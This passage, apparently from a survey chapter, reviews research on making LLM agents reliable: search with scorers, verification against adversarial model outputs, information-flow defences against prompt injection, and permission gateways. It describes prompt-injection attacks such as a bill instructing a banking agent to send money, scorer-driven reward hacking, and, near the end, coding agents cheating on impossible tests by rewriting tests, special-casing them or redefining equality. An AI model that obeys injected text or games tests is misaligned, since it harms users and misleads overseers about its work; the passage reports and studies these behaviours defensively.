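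Planning programs use the angelic reading for a different purpose. Someone who earns a PhD carries out millions of small actions, such as striking a key, and no planner can consider them all. A planner has to start with high-level actions, such as "deliver a conference talk", and fill in the details later. Bhaskara Marthi, Stuart Russell and Jason Wolfe proposed in 2007 that a plan made of these actions should count as working if at least one way of carrying it out reaches the goal. This is reasonable because the planner itself will choose the details, and it will choose them to reach the goal.

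Listing every result that a long plan could reach would take too much time, so the planner uses two estimates. The narrow estimate contains only results that the planner can certainly reach, and the wide one contains every result that it might reach. The planner commits to the plan if a result in the narrow estimate meets the goal, and drops the plan if no result in the wide estimate does. Otherwise, it works out the plan in more detail. Wolfe's *Hierarchical Methods for Optimal Long-Term Planning* reports an algorithm of this kind that can be exponentially faster than earlier ones. The planner must have a correct description of what its actions do for this to work.

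### EnCompass

*ENCOMPASS* (Li, Solar-Lezama and colleagues, 2025) applies angelic choice to AI agents. It presents EnCompass, a Python framework suited to agents in which an ordinary program fixes the steps and calls a language model for each subtask. The programmer writes the agent as if every model call returned a good answer, and EnCompass searches for a run in which every call does.

Li and colleagues call this *probabilistic angelic nondeterminism*. Floyd's program could list the eight rows of a chessboard and try each one, but nobody can list everything a language model might write, so EnCompass can only sample the model again.

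In EnCompass, the programmer adds two kinds of instruction to the agent's code. The first, a *branchpoint*, marks a place to which the search may return, usually just before a model call. When a run reaches a branchpoint, EnCompass saves the program's position and the values of its variables. The second records a score for the run so far. The code that calculates this score is called the *scorer*. The search repeatedly picks a saved state, copies it and runs the copy to the next branchpoint, where it saves the new state. Finally, it returns the result of the run with the best score.

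The programmer can switch between search algorithms by changing a few settings:

- *Global best-of-N* runs the whole agent N times and keeps the best run.
- *Local best-of-N* tries each step N times and keeps the best result before starting the next step.
- *Beam search* keeps several unfinished runs, extends each of them in several ways and keeps the best extensions.

The choice of algorithm can matter a lot. Suppose an agent must take five steps, the model gets each one right half the time, and the scorer always recognises a correct step. Twenty model calls are enough for four complete runs. Each run has a 1 in 32 chance of being right throughout, so global best-of-N succeeds about 12% of the time. With the same twenty calls, local best-of-N can try every step four times, and it succeeds with probability (15/16)⁵, or about 72%. In practice, a mistake in one step may become apparent only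 in a later one, when local best-of-N has already discarded the alternatives but beam search still has some of them.

The main case study is an agent that translates Java programs into Python, one file at a time. For each file, the model writes an outline and then translates the individual methods (named pieces of code). To check a translation, the model writes a script that generates test inputs, code that runs the Java original on them, and code that runs the Python version. The agent then compares the outputs. Each of these five model calls has a branchpoint before it. The agent keeps its files in Git, a version-control system, so that parallel runs don't overwrite each other's work.

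The core of the agent has 597 lines of code. Adding search took the following changes:

| Change | With EnCompass | In plain Python |
|---|---|---|
| lines added | 75 | 423 |
| lines changed | 8 | 24 |
| lines removed | 0 | 9 |
| new functions | 1 | 20 |
| lines indented differently | 0 | 189 |

Li and colleagues compared six search strategies on a Java repository of 622 lines. Each doubling of the budget improved accuracy by about the same amount. Beam search over both files and methods did best, although its lead over beam search on files alone could easily be due to chance (p = 0.2). On four larger repositories, where each run cost between $13.50 and $39, this method again did better overall than global and local best-of-16.

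The paper plots these accuracies but doesn't list the numbers, and two university reports describe them differently. MIT News' *Helping AI agents search to get the best results* reports a boost of 15 to 40 percent, with 16 times as many model calls. Caltech's *Helping AI Systems Recover from Mistakes and Find Optimal Solutions* reports a rise from 15 percent to 40 percent.

How accuracy is measured is a bigger problem than the wording. "Accuracy" here is the share of test inputs on which the Java and Python outputs match, and the model wrote the tests. Three of the five branchpoints come before calls that write part of the tests. A run can therefore score well because its translation is right or because its tests are easy, and choosing the run with the highest score does not distinguish between the two.

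Two smaller case studies avoid this problem because they measure success with something the scorer does not use. In one, the agent solves grid puzzles from the ARC benchmark. The model gets about three worked examples, guesses the rule and writes code for it. The scorer runs the code on those examples, but the final mark depends on a new grid. With GPT-4o, an older model, accuracy on 60 puzzles was 24% without search, 36% with best-of-8 and 39% with best-of-36. The total costs were about $3, $23 and $96. Search therefore improved accuracy on the new grids, but most of the gain came from the first eight attempts.

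In the other study, the agent solves hard programming problems. The model writes tests to guide the search, and hidden tests determine whether the final program passes. Going from 5 attempts to 13 raised the pass rate from about 36% to 38%, which is within the margin of error. But the search matched the best result of the original agent, which revises its own answers in a loop, at about 70% of the cost. Weak tests may be one reason for the small gain, since the search can't pick the better of two programs if both pass the model's tests.

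With EnCompass, the programmer must choose the branchpoints and write a good scorer. EnCompass is also less useful when the model chooses the steps, because then there is no fixed program to mark with branchpoints.

### Oracular programming

*A Modular Foundation for Building LLM-Enabled Software* (Laurent and Platzer, 2025) presents a similar approach called *oracular programming*. EnCompass adds search to an existing agent, whereas an oracular program starts from a *strategy*, a program with open choices that defines a search tree. Each open choice is a branching point, and a failed check is a dead end.

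A separate *policy* determines which branches of the tree to search, how often to ask the model and how much to spend. The model proposes answers at the branching points and can also estimate how promising a branch looks. The programmer can replace the policy without changing the strategy. A third part of the program contains worked examples for the model. Each example is tied to a path through the tree, so a test fails if a change to the strategy makes the example out of date.

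One of Laurent and Platzer's strategies writes a program for a given specification. The model proposes a program, estimates how likely it is to be correct and then writes a proof. The strategy returns the program only if a proof checker accepts the proof.

They tested the approach on 124 problems that ask for a *loop invariant*, a condition that stays true each time a program goes round a loop. An automatic prover often needs one to verify the program. Their agent asked a small, cheap model for many short suggestions, tried to prove them, and used the proved ones to help with later proofs. The comparison agents repeated a single cycle in which the model suggested invariants, read the prover's response and tried again.

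| Agent | Problems solved | Average cost per problem |
|---|---|---|
| search with GPT-4o mini | 124 | 0.12 cents |
| single loop with GPT-4o mini | 120 | 1.64 cents |
| single loop with GPT-4o | 113 | 3.19 cents |
| single loop with o3 | 124 | 1.90 cents |

The small model with search solved as many problems as o3, a much stronger model, at about a sixteenth of the price. Wrong suggestions did little harm because each cost a fraction of a cent and the prover rejected it.

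### Trusting the scorer instead of the model

The loop-invariant agent splits its choices in the same way as a shield. For correctness, the model's choice is demonic, because the prover accepts only valid proofs whatever the model suggests. Whether the agent finds a proof, and how much effort that takes, depends on the model's skill.

Good results from such a system are therefore weak evidence about the model's goals. The search requires the model to produce a good answer occasionally and the scorer to recognise it. If one answer in ten is good, 16 independent attempts include at least one good answer about 81% of the time. That figure is the same whether the bad answers are honest mistakes, random text or attempts at sabotage.

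An ally has to share the specifier's goal, know the relevant facts and find the good option. Search helps find the option, and a trial run on a copy can reveal facts the model missed. The scorer has to supply the shared goal. EnCompass and oracular programming show that an unreliable model can do reliable work on tasks that a program can check, but they give no grounds for trusting the same model with tasks that have no such check.

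### When the scorer leaves something out

A search returns whatever the scorer rates highest, so the specifier benefits only as far as the scorer captures the goal. Suppose the mailbox user's scorer counts only the gigabytes freed. Option A scores 4, B scores 3 and C scores 5, so the search picks C, which loses the document. This is still an angelic choice, but for the wrong postcondition. If the scorer gave 0 to any result without the document, the search would pick A. A penalty of only half a point would be too small, because C would still win with 4.5.

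More searching makes such an omission more harmful. If the agent that picks C 1% of the time is run with best-of-N and the scorer that counts only gigabytes, C is selected whenever it appears among the N attempts. The user's chance of losing the document rises from 1% without the search to about 15% with 16 attempts and about 63% with 100.

Real scorers are more likely to be imperfect than blind. Suppose the scorer does look for the document but overlooks a loss one time in ten, independently for each attempt. The table gives the chance of losing the document with each scorer:

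| Attempts | Counts only gigabytes | Overlooks 1 loss in 10 | Never overlooks a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 2% | 0.2% | 0.01% |
| 16 | 15% | 1.6% | almost 0 |
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% | almost 0 |

In the middle column, a second attempt removes most of the risk, because a good result usually scores higher than a C that the scorer has detected. With 100 attempts, the scorer is fairly likely to miss at least one C, which is then chosen because C frees the most space.

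Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bid often comes from someone who has overestimated the item's value. They say that as the search grows, true quality may keep rising, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. They propose stopping at the number of attempts where true quality peaks, or choosing among the high scorers partly at random. Tuning either method requires some measurements of true quality, which the user may not have. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) finds that the decline can occur even on checkable problems, though only in some datasets.

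*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on simulated robots. A model proposes up to 75 short movements, a simulator predicts where each one leads, and the robot carries out the one with the best score for progress and safety. The researchers deliberately put errors into the predictions, for example by making the simulated arm respond too strongly to commands.

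In the hardest tasks near human hands, going from 30 candidates to 75 lowered the share of tasks that the robot completed safely from 82% to 70% and raised safety violations from 10% to 18%. Khattar and colleagues picked out this group because it showed the effect clearly, and the fall in safe completion was 6 episodes out of 50. Over all 60 tasks and all three kinds of error, searching still helped a little. Going from one candidate to 75 raised safe completion from 43.8% to 47.0% and lowered violations from 10.3% to 9.1%. With an accurate simulator, 75 candidates gave 49.8% safe completion and 4.5% violations. On average, the errors removed most of the safety benefit of searching but did not make searching harmful.

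No filter based on the simulator's own predictions can catch an unsafe movement that the simulator predicts to be safe. Khattar and colleagues applied one such filter, which discards every movement predicted to be unsafe, to saved decisions from one set of runs. The number of decisions in which the robot would still have taken an unsafe movement rose from 95 with 5 candidate movements to 161 with 75. Choosing partly at random among the high-scoring movements helped modestly with some kinds of error.

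The simulator's errors in this experiment were accidental, and the model proposing the movements did nothing to exploit them. Experiments with coding agents have found that a model that can infer how the scorer works may deliberately exploit its flaws.

### Choices that the software can't take back

Search also needs a way to try an option without committing to it. *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* (2025), a survey, points out that most search methods assume the agent can return to an earlier state. That assumption holds for puzzles and simulations, but an agent can't unsend an email, reverse a financial trade or take back a dose of medicine.

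*Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's context, the text and information it has gathered, from the state of the outside world. Software can always restore the context to an earlier point, but whether the outside world can be restored depends on the action. Some actions, such as reading a message, change nothing. Others cannot be exactly reversed, but a second action can repair the damage well enough, such as sending a correction after a mistaken email. For the rest, no remedy exists or the remedy is too burdensome. If an agent deletes the oldest mail and then rolls back only its context, it has no record of the deletion, but the mail is still gone.

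Developers have extended what software can undo. EnCompass copies a program's variables, and the Java agent needed Git to restore its files. *Planarian* (2026) saves and copies an agent's whole *sandbox*, the closed-off environment in which it works. In one test, a language model plays a video game. When its character dies, the model returns to an earlier saved point, tries another plan and reaches a higher score.

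Returning to an earlier state is harder on live websites, because the agent doesn't control the server. *WebOperator* (2025) rebuilds the earlier state in a second browser tab by repeating the agent's steps there. It switches the main session over only if every step works and the pages match the saved ones. This reduces the risk of a failed return, but it doesn't cancel an order the agent has already placed.

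The alternative is to predict the result before acting, as the robots did, in which case a wrong prediction can lead to a bad choice. Testing option C on a complete copy of the mailbox would show that it loses the document. But if the agent has to choose between the East and West backup sites before an outage, a trial upload to East shows only that East is working now, not whether it will work during the outage.

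## Systems verified against every choice the model could make

An agent that searches for a good result needs a scorer and a way to undo or predict bad results. Safety requires neither if the program around the model permits only acceptable actions. A programmer can prove that the program has this property before it runs, by replacing the model with an unknown that may return anything and showing that the property holds for every possible output. This is the demonic reading of the model's choice.

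### A proof that leaves the model out

Suppose a short program stands between the model and the mailbox. It asks the model to choose between options A and B and stores the reply as r. If r is exactly "A", the program runs option A; otherwise it runs option B. The goal is still 3 GB of free space and a surviving document.

Every possible r leads to option A or option B, and the earlier calculation showed that both options reach the goal whenever the document exists at the start. The weakest precondition is therefore "for every text r, the document exists at the start", which simplifies to "the document exists at the start" because it doesn't depend on r. The proof uses facts about the two options and the program's test but assumes nothing about the model, so it holds whether r is a sensible answer, a blank line or a demand to delete everything.

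The protection comes from the program's design. If the program ran whatever command the reply contained, r could be any command the mail server accepts, including option C, and the weakest precondition would be false.

The proof also relies on three conditions. Options A and B must have the effects that the calculation assumes. The model must have no other route to the mailbox, such as the account password. The program must run option B if no reply arrives within a time limit.

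### Agent skills

Many agents have far more than two options. A *skill* extends an agent with a package of written instructions for a task, often including scripts that the agent can run. A *manifest* lists the capabilities the skill needs, such as reading files or contacting websites. In *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, Metere (2026) sets out to prove that a skill never uses a capability missing from its manifest, even if the model is an adversary that may request anything.

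The proof combines three checks. First, an analysis of the scripts collects every effect they could have, without running them. It is conservative, so if a script builds new code and runs it, the analysis assumes any effect is possible. The model's own requests go through a *dispatcher*, which rejects any request for an undeclared capability. Finally, a program searches all sequences of requests up to a fixed length for one that would change the outside world without an approved entry in the log.

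In Metere's worked example, a skill for summarising web pages declares two capabilities. The analysis finds that its script also writes to a cache folder, a capability missing from the manifest. The operator can then declare the extra capability or rewrite the script.

The guarantee assumes that the analysis misses no effect, that every request passes through the dispatcher, and that the rest of the software running the agent is correct. The proof does not verify the model itself or its ordinary messages to the user, which could reveal sensitive information without using any capability. It also does not cover changes in the outside world between approval and action, or an operator who is pressured into approving a request.

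Metere supports the guarantee with only proof sketches, and one of them doesn't establish the guarantee as defined. Under the definition, a skill violates its manifest if an undeclared capability appears anywhere in the record, even in a request that the dispatcher refused. A model could therefore cause a violation just by making the request. The sketch shows only that the dispatcher lets no undeclared request through, which is the property a user needs.

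The published software is also simpler than the method. It looks for risky script commands by matching text patterns, which doesn't show that the analysis catches every one. It searches for bad sequences by listing them all, which is practical for ten capabilities and eight requests (about 200 million sequences). But Metere's intended length is about 100 requests, and even three capabilities give 4¹⁰⁰ sequences of that length. The worked example instead reports a result from a solver, a program that can rule out many sequences at once.

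How well the manifest protects the mailbox user depends largely on how finely it divides capabilities. Option B deletes promotions, so a skill that offers it might declare "delete mail". Option C needs the same capability, so the skill could then lose the document while staying within its manifest.

### The LLMbda calculus

Some agents run code that the model writes, so they can't restrict the model to a fixed list of requests. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) proves a guarantee that covers these agents too. It defines the LLMbda calculus, a small programming language in which a program can prompt a model, start separate conversations with it and run the code it returns.

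They address *prompt injection*, in which an agent obeys text that it was only supposed to read. For example, a banking agent might open a bill from a stranger and find an instruction to send money. One defence is to examine each text for signs of an attack, but this can miss some attacks. The LLMbda calculus instead tracks where information came from.

Every value in a program carries a label, which can mark it as untrusted, secret, both or neither. When the program combines values, the result takes on all their labels. An action also takes on the labels of the values used to decide on it, so if the program tests a secret balance and acts on the answer, that action counts as depending on a secret. Conversations have labels too. Once untrusted text enters a conversation, the model's later replies in it are untrusted, and so is the result of any code they contain. A tool can check labels before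 it acts, so the payment tool can refuse an untrusted amount or recipient.

The main theorem is a form of *noninterference*. It applies to two runs whose starting situations look the same to an observer who may see only values with certain labels. The situations might differ only in a secret account balance. The visible results of the two runs then have *compatible* probabilities, meaning that a third set of probabilities, totaling at most 100%, gives each visible result at least as much probability as either run does.

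Suppose the program prints "yes" 50% of the time when the balance is high and 80% of the time when it is low, and otherwise never finishes. These runs are compatible because "yes" with probability 80% covers both. If a high balance led to "yes" 90% of the time and a low balance to "no" 90% of the time, covering both would require a total probability of 180%, so the theorem rules this out. When both runs always finish, compatible probabilities must be equal, so the observer learns nothing about the balance.

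The theorem therefore allows a program to leak a small amount of information through whether it finishes. A program that stops at a failed label check counts as not finishing. This exception is common in the field. Garby and colleagues prove that the difference between two runs is at most the average of their chances of not finishing.

The same theorem protects against untrusted text. If two situations differ only in that text, their trusted results have compatible probabilities. The text can stop the agent, but it can't otherwise influence a result that still counts as trusted.

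The theorem holds for every program in the language, whatever a reply contains and whatever code the program extracts from it. The formal proof treats the model as an *oracle*, which here means any function that returns a reply to a conversation, whereas the oracle in the theory of angelic choice always supplies the right answer. The real model is one of the functions the theorem covers. The one restriction is that a reply may depend only on the conversation and on chance, so the theorem would not cover a model that could get the balance in some other way.

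Garby and colleagues wrote their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The proofs cover the actual program that calls the model and runs the agent, which removes one common gap between a theorem and working software.

Strict labels can make legitimate tasks impossible. If a user asks an agent to pay the bill in a file, the amount has to come from the file, which is untrusted. The language therefore has an *endorse* instruction, which relabels an untrusted value as trusted. When programmers use it, they no longer require every possible value to be acceptable and instead rely on getting a good one. A second theorem shows that endorsing untrusted data can't cause secrets to leak.

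Garby and colleagues tested an agent written in the language on the banking part of AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. They combined 16 user tasks with nine attacks and ran each combination three times with each of three models, for 1,296 attacked runs. Two attacks succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to follow payment instructions in a file, and the attacker controlled the file's contents. Without endorsement, the labels blocked this attack, but the agent completed fewer tasks. With Qwen3.7-plus, one of the three models, it completed 30 of 48 attack-free runs, compared with 36 when it could endorse.

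The labels mattered mainly in 423 of the 1,296 runs, which covered 47 of the 144 combinations of task and attack. In the other 97 combinations, the agent had already written its plan before it read any untrusted text, and the plan didn't include the actions the attack needed. The bank and its tools were simulated inside the language. In a real system, someone would have to label each outside source correctly and put a check on each sensitive tool.

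### When permitted actions combine

A system can approve every action correctly and still permit a bad result. For example, an agent might be allowed to read the signed document and to send email outside the company, while the user wants the document's contents to stay inside. Reading the document reveals nothing to outsiders, and most emails are harmless. But an agent that does both could email the contents to someone outside.

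The sequence rule explains why a check on single actions misses this. Let c be true once the agent has read the document. Sending an email is guaranteed to be safe only if c is false, and reading the document makes c true. The weakest precondition for reading and then sending is therefore false, meaning that no starting state guarantees safety. A system that checks each request separately does not track c, so it must either ban one of the actions completely or allow the combination.

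*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) adds the missing record with a gateway outside the model that tracks which types of action an agent has already taken in a session. The gateway has a list of forbidden pairs, such as reading confidential files and sending messages outside, and refuses any action that would complete a pair. The list can also contain ordered sequences of three or more actions, for results that no single pair would reveal.

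Muruaga proves that if every forbidden outcome requires taking both actions in at least one listed pair, no sequence of approved actions can produce such an outcome. The proof again doesn't depend on any assumptions about the model. When the agent requested the second action in such a pair, the first would already be on record, so the gateway would refuse.

The theorem requires the list to be complete and to stay unchanged during a session, and the gateway to handle one request at a time. Otherwise, two agents could get approval for the two halves of a banned pair before the gateway had recorded either action. The user's declared task can lift the ban on a pair before the session starts, in which case the theorem covers only the remaining pairs.

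Completeness is the hardest condition to meet. In a test on the benchmark InjecAgent, the gateway blocked all 544 attempts to steal data when the list was complete, but 39.9% of them succeeded after Muruaga removed one pair from the list. The perfect score follows from the theorem once the list covers the benchmark's attacks, so it is little evidence that someone could write a complete list for a real company. In another 510 cases, the attack tried to cause harm directly, often with a single permitted action. The gateway let 60.4% of these through because there was no combination to detect.

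Muruaga also tested the gateway without relying on the model to resist attacks. In 609 combinations of task and attack from AgentDojo, Muruaga inserted the attacker's request right after the agent's first legitimate action. This is an experimental counterpart to the demonic reading, although it tries one bad move in each case rather than every possible one.

| Type of attack | Success without the gateway | Success with the gateway |
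|---|---|---|
| sending data or money out | 75–100%, depending on the setting | 0% |
| destroying data | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| manipulating records | 90.5% | 12.1% |

Eighteen attacks still succeeded. In 14 of them, the harmful action was the same type as the user's task, such as creating a calendar event, and the gateway doesn't check an action's details. In the other four, the list lacked the relevant pair.

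The protection reduced the share of user tasks the agent completed by 13.9 percentage points across 949 pairings of task and attack, or by 8.6 points when a simulated human could approve some of the refused actions. The record also restarts with each session, so the gateway can't detect a combination spread over two sessions. The theorems have not been checked by computer, and all the tests used artificial tasks.

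### Authority that can only shrink

Another kind of combination arises when one agent passes work to a second agent that has permissions the first lacks. The first can then get something done that nobody authorised it to do. Muruaga's system prevents this by narrowing permissions and budgets at each handover, and Muruaga proves that the resources a compromised agent could affect never grow along the chain.

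Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution*, give general rules for combining two sets of permissions. The combination keeps only the tools and data that both sets allow, takes the smaller budget, and includes every requirement for human approval or record-keeping that appears in either. Suppose a coordinating agent asks a helper to clean up the mailbox:

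| | Coordinator | Helper | Helper working for the coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| mailbox options | A, B | B, C | B |
| budget | $10 | $20 | $10 |
| human approval for deletions | no | yes | yes |
| records required | all requests | all deletions | both |

The coordinator can't reach option C through the helper, and the helper gains neither option A nor the right to skip approval. Tripathi and colleagues prove that the combined policy is never looser than either original, and that it is the least restrictive policy with this property.

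Removing options from an untrusted agent is safe as long as some useful option remains. Tripathi and colleagues therefore reject a chain of agents that no longer has a tool the task requires.

Budgets need an additional rule. If the coordinator has $10 left and starts three helpers at once, each with a $10 limit, no single handover increases the budget, but the helpers can spend $30 in total. The algebra therefore requires that the helpers' budgets, plus whatever the coordinator keeps, add up to no more than $10.

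Tripathi and colleagues also draw a distinction that resembles the one between angelic and demonic choice. An agent is *capable* of a task if at least one possible run reaches the goal, and a run is *reliable* if every action in it meets the rules. But reliability is a property of one run, not of all the runs the agent might choose. The worst-case protection comes from a gate that checks whichever action the agent proposes.

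In the paper's test, the gate stopped or restricted 798 of 842 unsafe actions, or 94.8%, compared with 67.1% for a system that checked only user roles and lists of permitted tools. None of the 188 handovers weakened the security level, compared with 31 under the simpler system. The share of tasks completed fell from 90.7% to 86.9%.

The gate missed 44 unsafe actions even though the theorems allow no exceptions. Tripathi and colleagues attribute the failures to wrong or missing information, such as a confidential document with the wrong classification. By their inequality, the probability of allowing an unsafe action is at most the probability that the gate's information is wrong plus the probability of a mistake when the information is right, which is the only part the theorems concern.

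### Bounds for one particular model

A proof that covers every possible reply is of little use when the reply itself is what the user wants. If a user asks for a polite letter, some possible replies are rude, and restricting the model's tools will not change that. The user needs to know how likely the particular model is to write a rude letter.

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) computes guaranteed limits on such probabilities. A language model produces text in small pieces called *tokens* and assigns a probability to each possible next token. BEAVER uses these probabilities to build a tree of possible responses, always extending the most probable unfinished one. When a response is complete, a separate program checks whether it meets the requirement.

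At any point in the search, some responses have passed, some have failed, and the rest are unresolved. If the responses that passed account for 60% of the probability and those that failed account for 15%, the chance of an acceptable response is between 60% and 85%. These limits get tighter as the search continues and are valid whenever it stops.

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five models whose weights (the numbers set during training) are public. One task used 300 prompts designed to provoke toxic text. The average lower and upper limits on the chance of a non-toxic response were 68.4% and 90.8% for Qwen3-4B, and 3.1% and 31.7% for Gemma-3-12B. Across all five models, BEAVER identified 7.6 times as many prompts with less than a 90% chance of a non-toxic response as a method that sampled responses at random did, and it ran the models less often.

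In the mailbox example, suppose BEAVER showed that a model outputs a request for option C with a probability between 0.5% and 1.5%. With a document worth 100 points, the user could accept a probability below about 4%, so delegating would be justified even at the upper limit. But the result would apply only to one set of weights, the model's standard random sampling and one exact prompt, which would change if the mailbox held different messages. The responses in BEAVER's tests were also at most 32 tokens long, roughly a sentence or two, and the search becomes much harder as responses get longer.

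### What a new model or a new tool changes

BEAVER's calculation would need repeating after a model update, but the mailbox proof would still hold. The experiments by Garby and colleagues illustrate the difference, because changing the model mainly affected how useful their agent was. In runs without attacks, the agent completed 36 of 48 with two of the models and 31 with the third. The number of successful attacks hardly varied, at two, zero and zero out of 432.

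The proofs also hold if a new model is far more capable or has worse intentions, as long as something other than the model enforces the limits on its actions. A new tool is more likely than a new model to invalidate a proof. If a developer gives the mailbox agent a general command line, the agent gains options that the proof doesn't cover, even if the model is the same.

The approach also depends on stating the requirement in terms a program can check, such as "the document still exists" or "no untrusted value reaches the payment tool". These checks don't guarantee an accurate summary of the week's mail, because an agent could use only declared capabilities, respect every label and avoid every forbidden pair, and still leave out the one message the user needed to read.

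## Experiments on requirements left out of the instructions

When a user asks a model to summarize the week's mail, the instructions may leave the model to choose which messages to include. An angelic chooser would always include the message the user needed, but with a demonic one the user could count only on what the instructions state. Researchers have measured how often language models meet unstated requirements, and what they do when the written test of success differs from what the specifier wants.

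### How often models guess an unstated requirement

In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) studied *prompts*, the standing instructions that developers write for an application with many customers. In one example, a travel adviser's prompt requires a friendly tone and rules out bookings but doesn't mention visas. When a customer asks for a week in China in July, the model may or may not bring up the visa rules.

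They collected 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: giving travel advice, explaining code and describing products. Some came from published prompts, some from a language model's list of ways the task could go wrong, and some from errors that smaller models had made. A requirement stayed on the list if at least one of three human annotators considered it important. A short program or a language model then checked each answer against each requirement. On a sample, the language model's verdicts agreed with human ones 95.6% of the time.

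Each prompt stated a rotating set of 10 of the 20 requirements, so that the researchers could compare how often models met each requirement when it was stated and when it wasn't. They tested GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3, all older models. Leaving out a requirement lowered the rate at which models met it by 22.6% on average, and by as much as 93.1%. But in 41.1% of cases, the models met the unstated requirement at least 98% of the time.

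| Requirements left out of the prompt | Share that models met at least 98% of the time |
|---|---|
| all | 41.1% |
| about format, such as opening with a summary | 70.7% |
| found in developers' existing prompts | 65.2% |
| conditional, such as warning about bad weather | 22.9% |

The models therefore did much better than demonic choice and much worse than angelic choice. They did worst on conditional requirements, which matter only in particular circumstances, so a developer who tries a few ordinary questions may never see a model miss one.

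The guesses were also unstable. The rate at which models met an unstated requirement had a standard deviation of 8.9% across prompts, more than twice that for stated requirements. Yang and colleagues then compared three successive versions each of GPT-4o and Llama 3. Most updates made little difference or helped, but 5.9% of unstated requirements got worse by more than 20%, almost double the share for stated ones. One small GPT-4o update made the model 48% less likely to write skimmable answers.

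Whether a model meets a requirement left out of its instructions is better described by a probability than by "angelic" or "demonic" choice. Each requirement needs its own probability, which holds only for one version of the model and one wording of the prompt. A developer who has measured 99% for the current version should plan with a range for the next one.

### Why stating everything didn't help

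Stating every requirement is only a partial remedy, because the models met requirements less reliably when a prompt contained many of them. They met a single requirement 98.7% of the time. With 19 in the prompt, the average fell to 79.7% for Llama 3.3 and 85.0% for GPT-4o, which means that GPT-4o missed almost three of the 19 per answer on average.

Some requirements conflicted, since a product description that is easy to skim may break other formatting rules. But many failures involved no obvious conflict, such as GPT-4o becoming 81.3% less likely to use analogies and examples. Yang and colleagues attribute these failures to the models' limited ability to follow many instructions at once.

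Each requirement added to a language model's instructions can make the model more likely to miss the others. In the refinement calculus, by contrast, adding a requirement to the postcondition is always a refinement and never removes a guarantee.

Yang and colleagues therefore had a program search for the best set of requirements to state. The resulting prompts scored 3.8% higher than the originals and were more than 40% shorter, partly because they left out requirements the model met anyway. Omitting these requirements means trusting the model to keep meeting them, which the next update may make unsafe, so the researchers recommend continuing to test all the requirements, including the unstated ones.

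Leaving out part of the instructions can occasionally improve the model's work. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) lists 54 cases in which Claude Sonnet 4 failed a programming problem with the full description but solved it after part of it was removed. In nine of them, a stated limit, such as the maximum size of the input, had led the model to try a clever shortcut that contained a bug. Without the limit, it wrote a simpler program that worked. The list contains only successes, so it doesn't show how often an omission helps.

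### Missing requirements in newer models

Studies from 2026 have tested newer models on other tasks, but none of those below repeats Yang and colleagues' experiment. In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) gave 16 models 205 requests that looked simple but had a hidden complication, such as a privacy boundary or a risk of catastrophic damage. An ally has to know the relevant part of the state, and here the agent could discover the complication by looking around its simulated environment. The best model passed 48.3% of the scenarios.

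*Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) found that developers often cannot detect a gap in a prompt by running it several times and checking whether the answers disagree. When researchers made coding tasks incomplete, the models' answers became 2.79 times as inconsistent on average. On a large fraction of the tasks, however, a model repeated one interpretation, so its answers did not reveal that others were possible.

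Agents could also ask about unclear constraints, but *AM-Bench* (2026) found that they seldom did, and that they followed these constraints less well than clear ones. Asking has limits because users don't always know what they require. In the simulations of *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026), the user starts with a partial and possibly mistaken idea of the requirements and discovers a missing one through the problems it causes, such as an order charged twice.

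### Tests that no honest program can pass

A travel adviser gains nothing by forgetting to mention visas, but if the tests for its code are wrong, a coding agent can pass them by departing from the user's request.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) created this situation deliberately. It took self-contained programming problems from LiveCodeBench and repair tasks on real software projects from SWE-bench. A language model then altered the tests so that no correct program could pass them. In a *one-off* task, one expected answer is wrong. For example, the specification might describe a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires it to reject 7. In a *conflicting* task, two tests require different results for the same input.

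Any pass counts as cheating, because a program that follows the specification must fail. Some agents rewrote the tests, which the instructions forbade. Others added a special case for the faulty test, made the program count its own calls so that it could return a different result for the same input the second time, or redefined "equal" so that every comparison succeeded.

In the refinement calculus, a demand to meet a specification and also pass tests that contradict it is a miracle, like the mailbox task after the user has banned every option. ImpossibleBench measures what agents do when given such a demand. In the main experiments, the prompt included an instruction to stop and explain if the agent found a flawed test, so the agent could respond honestly, but it would not pass by doing so.

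GPT-5, then one of the strongest models, cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. The SWE-bench figures are inexact because some of the alterations broke the test files, for example by preventing them from compiling. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a later paper that used the benchmark, excluded 54 of 348 one-off tasks and 66 of 348 conflicting ones for this reason.

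Zhong and colleagues also found more cheating on tasks whose original versions were easy. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) reports the reverse for eight models on twenty coding tasks, where more models tended to try to cheat on the harder tasks. The two findings may be compatible, because an agent has little reason to cheat on an easy task that has an honest solution, while an easy task without one may be easier to cheat on.

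### Newer models, and what one sentence can change

In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) ran the LiveCodeBench half on three Claude models from Anthropic. Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 21.7% of the tasks, Opus 5.5 on 2.8% and Haiku 5.5 on 1.7%. Sonnet cheated on 39 of the 90 one-off tasks and none of the 90 conflicting ones. It cheated only by adding special cases, and one special case can't satisfy two tests that contradict each other.

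*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) used 20 small tasks, each with four correct tests and one that contradicted the specification. The agent had to implement the specification without changing the test file, and the prompt said the task would be accepted when all tests passed. Each model made 120 attempts under varying conditions.

| Model | Attempts with cheating | Cheating attempts that clearly explained the conflict |
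|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | – |
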